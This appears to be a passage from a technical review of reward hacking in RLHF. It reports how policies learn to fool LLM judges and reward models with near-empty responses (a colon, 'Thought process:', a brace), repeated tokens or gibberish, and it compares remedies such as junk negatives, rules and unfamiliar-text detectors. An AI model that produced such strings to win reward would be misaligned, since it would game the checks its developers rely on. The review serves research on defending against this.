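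The table gives the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted a colon. The first two datasets in the table cover many subjects. Of the other three, GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH contains harder school problems and AIME contains competition problems. The last column gives the average over all ten responses and all five datasets.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All ten responses |
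|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 49.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 12.1 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 29.6 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| General-Verifier | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.0 |

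A judge's resistance to one string is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. General-Verifier, a small model trained to compare answers, mostly rejected the colon but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, more than twice its rate for the colon.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger judges aren't always more reliable, though. In the Qwen2.5 family, those with 32 or 72 billion parameters accepted more of the ten responses than those with 7 to 14 billion.

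### Why a judge would accept a missing answer

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, compare their own answer with the reference, and output YES if the two match, without really checking the response. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so judges solving the question themselves can't be the whole explanation.

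Another of their experiments, run for a different purpose, is relevant to the idea that judges solve the questions themselves. They had four judges reason in writing before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. If the idea is right, written reasoning should make solving the questions easier, and false positives should then be most common on easy problems. The table shows the average false positive rate for the ten responses, first without and then with written reasoning.

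| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

With written reasoning, all four judges accepted fewer empty responses as the problems got harder, as the hypothesis predicts. The figures without reasoning fit less well. Llama 3 8B accepted empty responses on 82.0% of AIME problems, and a model that small could hardly have solved many of those before writing its first word, so it must have had some other tendency to say YES.

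Two other groups recorded judges writing in the missing answer themselves. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was a single opening brace, "{". In its reasoning, the judge treated the brace as {0.3}, a set with one member, and concluded that the two answers were equal. Li and colleagues found that General-Verifier made up answers for solutions that stopped before reaching one. A near-empty response seems to work partly because the judge can supply the missing answer, which it can't do when the response already gives a wrong number.

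### Training a judge on truncated answers

To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on responses that contain no answer. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which typically announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences NO, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples, and compared the result with an earlier judge built from the same model using only the original 160,000.

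| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those and 20,000 truncated responses | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came before the truncated responses were added, either from ordinary grading examples or from the different prompt that the trained judges use. Adding the truncated responses helped most on NaturalReasoning, where it cut the acceptance rate for a colon from 11.0% to 2.9% and for "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%. The repaired judge still agreed with human graders about as well as before.

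None of the ten test responses was among the new examples, so the correction spread from full sentences to punctuation and blank spaces, which the training loss does not guarantee. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge. Retrained scalar reward models have passed tests on old exploits and then failed on new ones, and the same could happen here.

### Judges that reason and judges that classify

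Huang and colleagues saw a judge fail during GRPO training without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker graded each response first, and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters then reviewed the ones it rejected. On such responses, fine-tuning had raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's rating of the same policy fell. Most of the responses that the judge wrongly accepted were either a single character, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless characters. Ordinary training had again produced gibberish, even though this judge was given the reference answer.

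The researchers then tried empty symbols, gibberish and other strings on a range of judges and 471 problems. An empty symbol is a single character such as a brace or an asterisk, and the gibberish is a random string of 1,000 characters.

| Judge | Form of verdict | Empty symbols accepted | Gibberish accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Written out | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written out | 23.6% | 20.8% |
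| The same model after fine-tuning | Written out | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| General-Verifier | Written out | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Written out | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Label only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| xVerify-3B | Label only | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two xVerify models are language models that their developers trained as classifiers, to output "Correct" or "Incorrect" straight away. When Huang and colleagues used the larger one in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment at every checkpoint they list up to step 550. Accuracy on competition problems was highest at the end.

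They offer two explanations. One is that written reasoning can lead a judge to a wrong verdict, as with {0.3}, and a classifier writes none. The other is that training on labels may teach a classifier to ignore features unrelated to correctness. The results of Zhao and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their general-purpose judges had to answer with a bare YES or NO, without written reasoning, and several still accepted a colon most of the time, while the judges they trained on labelled responses rarely did.

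Qwen2.5-72B looks robust in the tests by Huang and colleagues, although it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. For judges without special training, Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt and included an instruction to reject nonsense.

Accuracy on normal responses doesn't reveal these weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports how well several of the same judges graded 1,000 of a policy's own responses, half of them correct. General-Verifier scored 0.988 and xVerify-0.5B scored 0.985, but General-Verifier accepted random characters about 90 times as often.

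The rates in the table don't reliably predict what happens in training either. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted more gibberish before fine-tuning than after, but the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same starting policy learned to write "{" for the fine-tuned judge. The difference could also be due to chance, since only one run is reported for each judge on these problems.

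### Likely strings and unlikely ones

A search guided by gradients can find strings that no policy would ever write. Li and colleagues argue that strings a language model is likely to write matter more, because training can only reinforce what the policy samples. They measure likelihood with perplexity, which for a string of n tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | earlier text) )

A string of n tokens with perplexity P has a probability of P⁻ⁿ. In the comparison, three-token strings found by greedy coordinate gradient had perplexities of a million or more, so each had a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁸. A three-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of one in a thousand. Each training run drew 8,000 responses, so a string with a perplexity of 10 would probably appear several times, while the strings from greedy coordinate gradient almost certainly wouldn't appear.

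One study collected strings of one to seven tokens with perplexities between about 1 and 100 and used each one as the whole response. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. A question counted if any string in the collection worked, and a collection could contain hundreds. The median single string succeeded on 30.3% of questions. Some did much better. The string "Okay," fooled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

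The strings were much less effective when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong answer. At least one string worked on 58.1% of questions for one Llama-based judge and 27.5% for another, but on no more than 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. This fits the idea that the judge fills in a missing answer, since these responses already contained one.

They also ran ordinary GRPO with the Qwen3 judge and a half-billion-parameter policy, without showing the policy any of the strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of the run's 8,000 responses. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. Empty responses made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives. One GSM8K run produced 5,629 of the total, so the number of collapsed runs is a better measure of how common the problem was.

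A policy could quickly stop writing coherent solutions. In one MATH run, its solutions were coherent for the first 150 steps. By step 167 it was repeating the code fragment "AuthProvider" more than 30 times in a response, which the judge accepted. From step 169 its responses were empty.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject their strings and repeated the runs. None of the 20 collapsed, and the number of accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. The judge still had weaknesses that the policy hadn't found. A new search produced strings that fooled it on about 10% of questions, where a question again counts if any string worked.

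The argument omits that a policy can reach unlikely strings gradually, as the toy reward model illustrated. That is probably how the policy came to write "AuthProvider" 30 times. The random characters in the run by Huang and colleagues were at least as unlikely at the start, though many different random strings may have worked on that judge.

### A common token and a rare response

The colon is among the most common tokens in any language model's training text, unlike the reserved tokens in the strings that earned high scores from a scalar reward model. But hardly any solution to a mathematics problem consists only of a colon, so the combination of a question, a reference answer and a response without an answer is out-of-distribution. The repair by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading, because their truncated sentences taught the judge that a response may stop before it answers and taught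 it nothing about rare tokens.

The policy's side of the calculation is similar. The probability of a complete response includes the probability of stopping:

π(response) = π(its tokens) · π(stop after them)

If a policy opens one solution in 100 with "Thought Process:" and stops right there in one of every 1,000 such cases, one response in 100,000 will consist of that phrase alone. The failed run of Zhao and colleagues sampled about 120,000 responses, so at these rates it would have contained about one such response by chance.

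The KL penalty would hardly discourage such a response. Switching to it entirely adds 11.5 nats of KL divergence, which costs 0.12 at the coefficient of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used, while a policy that went from half its answers accepted to 90% would gain 0.4. (They also rescaled the rewards, which changes the exact balance.)

### Which errors training exploits

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty answer checkers and judges, published up to September 2026. They conclude that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, and the policy still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained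 the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

In Egashira's experiments, the damage grew with the product of how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much more reward it earned with the trigger than without. A false-positive rate therefore has to be compared with the policy's success rate. OpenAI o1 accepted a colon on 16.9% of GSM8K questions, but a policy that solves most of those questions would lose reward by always writing a colon. Claude 4 Sonnet's 50.2% on AIME is more dangerous, because a weak policy solves far fewer AIME problems than that. On a problem that the policy never solves, an accepted colon would be the only response in its GRPO group to earn any reward.

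This fits what happened when Li and colleagues replaced their small policy with a 7-billion-parameter one, which solved more problems. Its three runs on MATH each had between 96 and 191 false positives, below the threshold for collapse.

Evidence on defences is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

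## What reward-model training data would have to cover

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵²³⁰ different strings of 1,024 tokens. A billion human comparisons would contain two billion responses, or roughly one in 10⁵²²⁰ of those strings. Developers can't include every possible response in the training data, so a reward model has to learn something general about each kind of bad response from the data it gets.

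Only 128,000 responses are a single token long, few enough for Christian and colleagues to score them all, and only about 131 million strings consist of one token repeated between 1 and 1,024 times. Gibberish makes up nearly all the other possible strings, which are far more numerous, so a remedy that handles repetition may be useless against gibberish.

### Low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, analyses when accurate training data guarantee a good policy. Lukas (2025), one of its six authors, summarises the results in a post on the forum LessWrong. They use regret, which compares a policy's average true reward J with the best and worst achievable:

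regret(π) = (J(best) − J(π)) / (J(best) − J(worst))

Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and scoring errors are expressed as fractions of the true reward's range. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data. D is safe for an error level ε and a regret level L if, whenever a reward model's average error on D is at most ε, every policy that maximises the model's score has a regret below L.

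If D gives every response some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. For a single prompt answered in one step, the paper's sufficient condition reduces to

ε < L · p / √2

where p is the probability of the rarest response in D. In general, the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If the data were spread evenly over all strings of 1,024 tokens, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁵²³⁰, which no amount of training could achieve.

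A training distribution D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives that policy's responses a total probability below ε. If at least 1/ε policies have this much regret and no responses in common, every possible D is unsafe. The probabilities in D add up to one, so the responses of at least one of these policies must have a total probability of ε or less.

Degenerate text seems to meet the second condition easily. Each of the 128,000 tokens defines a policy that answers every prompt with 500 copies of that token. These policies are all terrible and no two share a response, so no dataset is safe for any ε of 1/128,000 or more.

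### A worked example

In this invented example, two reward models score three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Probability in the data | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Poor answer | 0.3999 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |

Model A is wrong only about the gibberish, so its average error is 0.0001 × 3, or 0.0003. The policy that maximises Model A's score always writes gibberish and has a regret of 1. Model B has an average error of 0.1, more than 300 times as large, but it ranks the good answer first, so the policy that maximises its score has a regret of 0.

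Testing on held-out data would probably miss the problem with model A. A test set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is gibberish.

### What a KL penalty changes

In the standard procedure, the reward model's comparisons come from the reference policy, so the KL penalty is heaviest on the strings missing from the data. The paper proves that, with this penalty, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy if the data give every response some probability, the average error is small enough, and the reference policy was not already optimal for the penalised objective.

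The paper also proves that, even with the penalty, data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe for RLHF if every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

The worked example, with β = 1 and the table's probabilities for the reference policy, helps explain why. With a score of 3, gibberish makes up only 0.09% of the optimal policy's output. To make up half of the output, it needs a score of about 10, which would raise the reward model's average error to only 0.001. If the reference policy wrote the gibberish once in a billion responses, the required score would be about 21.6 and the average error about 0.00000002. As a string becomes rarer, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the string's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability.

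These theorems concern the worst reward model that fits the data, which training may never produce. With β = 0.1, the string that Kwa and colleagues found would have needed a lead of more than 133 points. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and regards the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The paper also gives the exact condition for safety without a penalty as a set of linear inequalities, but computing them requires knowing the true reward.

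### Random junk as rejected examples

Random strings are the easiest rejected examples to produce, because a program can write them and nobody has to label them, but a good reward model already scores them low. On the Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, GPT-5's answers scored an average of 20.9 points higher than random strings. With a gap Δ that large, the factor σ(−Δ) in the gradient is less than one billionth, so such a pair would teach the reward model almost nothing. The factor is almost 1 for the gibberish that training found, because the reward model scores that gibberish well above the answer it is paired with.

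Scrambled prose may be more useful as training data. Before any training, 1.125% of the policy's scrambled responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. At that rate, 20,000 scrambled responses would include about 225 that the reward model ranks wrongly. A developer could score a large batch of scrambled responses and train the reward model only on those that beat good answers. This is an inference from one run, and Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the reward model.

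There is better evidence for training on junk that imitates a known failure. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 one-sentence responses, which needed no human labels and made up a ninth of their judge's training data. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled the other 160,000 responses, although it accepted about two-thirds of near-empty responses in their tests. The new judge mostly did not inherit this fault, even when trained without the added sentences, perhaps because Qwen had labelled ordinary attempts, which it judges more reliably. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 rejected examples, but they found them through a resource-intensive search for responses that fooled the reward model.

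### Fresh labels on the policy's own output

People recognise degenerate text at sight, so asking them to compare samples of the current policy's output should expose every kind of degenerate text it produces. Because the new training data come from these comparisons, any exploit that becomes common in the policy's output will also become common in the data.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that, according to a model of that data, would not have come next. They used a stronger reward model in place of human judges. The trained reward model agreed with it on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58.10% between unsupported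 ones; guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as the policy was trained.

The main obstacle is that human preferences are expensive and slow to collect. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes this as a bottleneck in building good reward models and proposes synthesising comparisons inside the network instead.

Timing is also a problem, because new comparisons are unlikely to include an exploit while it is still rare. If 1% of the policy's responses contain the exploit, 1,000 comparisons of two responses each will include about 20 examples. If the rate is one in 100,000, there is a 98% chance that they will include none. An exploit can also become common faster than people can label examples of it. In the run by Cheng and colleagues that ended in repetition, the collapse took five training steps. After such a collapse, developers would probably have to return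 to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a retrained reward model.

Labelling only the highest-scoring responses, or those to which the reference policy assigns the lowest probability, might reveal exploits sooner. None of the experiments described so far tested new human labels as a remedy for degenerate text.

### Rules outside the reward model

A rule can lower the reward for a whole family of strings without any training examples. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to explain their reasoning about charts, rewards long reasoning, which encourages padding. To discourage this, it gives no reward to responses with more than five consecutive newlines. It also phases in the reward for length, giving half at 100 tokens and the full amount above a higher threshold. Without such measures, training can collapse early and never recover.

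Such rules need almost no compute, but they catch only the patterns written into them. A policy could avoid the newline rule by putting a space after every fifth newline, just as Cheng and colleagues' policy switched from exact repetition to synonyms. Strict rules also penalise legitimate text, such as a table full of zeros or a song with a chorus.

Special tokens are easier to handle because the developer knows the full list. Excluding the reserved ones from sampling would stop a policy from writing them. Converting responses to text before scoring would help only if the tokeniser also read a reserved token's name as ordinary characters. Zhang and colleagues decoded each string to text and tokenised it again for the reward model, and strings full of reserved tokens still scored above GPT-5's answers. Neither excluding reserved tokens nor reading their names as ordinary characters would necessarily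 help against the paper's shuffled-vocabulary strings, which appear not to have relied on reserved tokens.

### Detecting unfamiliar responses

Instead of describing bad text, a developer can try to detect text unlike the training data and lower its reward. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tried a detector that needs only the reward model's scores. For two responses with scores r₁ and r₂, it computes

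energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

and treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliar text. When they translated English summaries into other languages, the translated pairs had higher energy than English ones 72.84% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

This detector would fail on nonsense strings that earn high scores, because a high score lowers the energy. Two answers that each score 17.48, GPT-5's average, have an energy of −18.2. Two gibberish strings that each score 43.78 have an energy of −44.5, so the detector would treat the gibberish as more familiar.

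LeVine and colleagues also damaged summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With light damage, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, but with heavy damage its confidence fell too. It was therefore most overconfident about partly garbled text, which a policy would have to write as training moved it from good answers to gibberish.

Later detectors look inside the network. In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, trained reward models to compress each response into a short, noisy vector before scoring it:

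loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + c · (information kept about the two responses)

The second term penalises the network for keeping details that do not help it predict people's choices. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to mark over-optimised responses, which included excessive caution, ignoring the request, and long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text. Most of the marked responses had vectors far from those of the starting model's responses. To turn this into a warning signal, the researchers grouped the policy's responses into clusters, multiplied each cluster's distance from the nearest starting response by the cluster's size, and added up the results. In one run the signal jumped between steps 600 and 700. They acknowledge that it lags somewhat and requires running the policy on test prompts.

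A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the response's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. If the vector had only one entry, d would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The share of responses improbably far from the mean can be used as a warning, and a multiple of d can be subtracted from the reward as a penalty. With Llama 2 7B and the same reward model, policies trained with this penalty won 57.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 on helpfulness prompts against policies trained with a KL penalty, and lost 13.0%. The gap was much smaller on harmlessness prompts, with 30.0% won and 24.2% lost.

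Developers cannot simply add this test to an existing reward model, because the method depends on the compressed vectors. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to bad responses. Compression could also make detection harder. If a gibberish string produces nearly the same vector as a good answer, it gets a similar score, and no test on the vector can separate the two. The experiments did not include gibberish found by deliberate search.

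The method of Dai and colleagues checks each token instead. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in its own training data. During training, a token that those data do not support gets the lowest possible value, and supported tokens keep their usual value:

value of a token = usual value if supported, lowest possible value if not

Unlike a KL penalty, this method lets the policy move anywhere within the reward model's data. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. In practice, a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the method needs a cut-off below which tokens count as unsupported. Repeated tokens could pass this cut-off because they are easy to predict.

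The prediction-error penalty that Yu and colleagues proposed works with an existing reward model and takes about as much computation per response as the reward itself. They trained the penalty only on school arithmetic, then tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. When they chose among 512 candidate responses, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward alone, 11.0% with the reward and the penalty, and 22.1% with the penalty alone, which picks the most familiar response.

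### Which remedy suits which text

Few experiments have tested these remedies on degenerate text, so most of this table is inference.

| Kind of text | Junk as rejected examples | Fresh human labels | Outside rules | Detection of unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | Probably works if the junk includes repetition | Work once the text is common | Catch exact copies, miss synonyms | Uncertain, since copies are easy to predict |
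| Near-empty response | Worked for an LLM judge | Work once the text is common | Catch missing answers where the format is fixed | Likely if the detector notices an early stop |
| Ordinary text in the wrong place | Needs mismatched responses, and some will still pass | Work once the text is common | Mostly fail | Doubtful, since each sentence is familiar |
| Gibberish found by optimisation | Random strings probably fail | Work once the text is common | Catch only listed tokens | Most promising, but untested |

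Rules suit the small families, where a short description covers almost every string. Gibberish has no short description, so it has to be detected and labelled. BLEURT's hotel review and the appended problems that caused errors in Rahman and colleagues' reward model are hard for a different reason, which is that the text itself is ordinary.

### What an archive of failures can certify

Developers can also search for many kinds of failure, archive the failures they find and use the archive to repair the reward model. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, August 2026) works out what developers can prove from such an archive.

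They divide possible failures into cells, such as "a large amount of padding", and search for the worst failure in each. A failure is an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score, and its severity is the size of the rise. Suppose that repair has brought the severity of a fraction ρ of the cells down to at most ε, and that no other cell has a severity above U afterwards. Then

average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · U

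and at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the cells have a severity above ε. However, ρ alone says nothing about the worst remaining cell. If all cells start out equally bad, repairing 99% of them leaves the worst case unchanged.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, scaled so that the worst was 1. A search gradually covered the cells, and each cell it covered counted as repaired.

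| Share of cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage, the formula gives an average severity of at most 0.041, but the worst cell still has a severity of 0.616. The worst cell matters more than the average for training, because a policy that finds that cell will return to it. The *Perils* theorems describe the same problem for responses instead of cells.

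A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between failures. If no possible failure is further than r from one that the developer has checked, and severity changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

worst severity ≤ ε + K · r

For gibberish, K may be too large for this to help. The strings from Zhang and colleagues gained more than 20 points from their last 256 tokens, so two strings that look close can have very different scores.

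The search also tried five kinds of edit at five sizes on a real process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When the step scores were averaged, 44 edits succeeded, raising the score by up to 0.294, but only one succeeded when the minimum step score was used. The gains came from padding, since in a control experiment filler with no content also raised scores and corrupting the solution without padding never did.

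Fine-tuning on the failures reduced the number of problems with a successful edit from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, but the largest rise in score fell only from 0.333 to about 0.2. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen attacks repaired the model at least as well as fine-tuning on the archive, so the archive's variety helped keep track of failures but did not improve the repair. All the failures used for repair came from one kind of edit, so it is unknown whether the repair would carry over to other kinds.

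### What benchmark accuracy measures

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model ranks better responses above worse ones in a fixed collection. This average can be high even if the model gives one kind of string an absurdly high score. Training also moves a policy towards the reward model's weaknesses, but the benchmark's collection doesn't change to cover them.

Even a top-ranked reward model can give gibberish high scores. The Llama-based model that Zhang and colleagues attacked ranked first on RewardBench 2, yet it scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers almost every time.

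Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce very different policies. Using Mistral-7B, Miao and colleagues compared their compressed reward model with an ordinary one. The compressed model scored 72.1% on the original RewardBench and the ordinary one scored 70.0%. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, they scored 73.6% and 73.7% respectively. But when the researchers trained a policy against each model without a KL penalty, GPT-4 preferred responses from the compressed model's policy on 75.5% of helpfulness prompts and responses from the ordinary model's policy on 8.6%.

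A benchmark would be more informative if it ran a fixed-budget search against each reward model and reported how far the best degenerate string outscored good answers. Adding random gibberish would not help much, because leading reward models already pass that test. A search that found a high-scoring degenerate string would prove that such strings exist, but finding none would be weaker evidence of robustness, since the policy of Tiwari and colleagues found an exploit that their search had missed.
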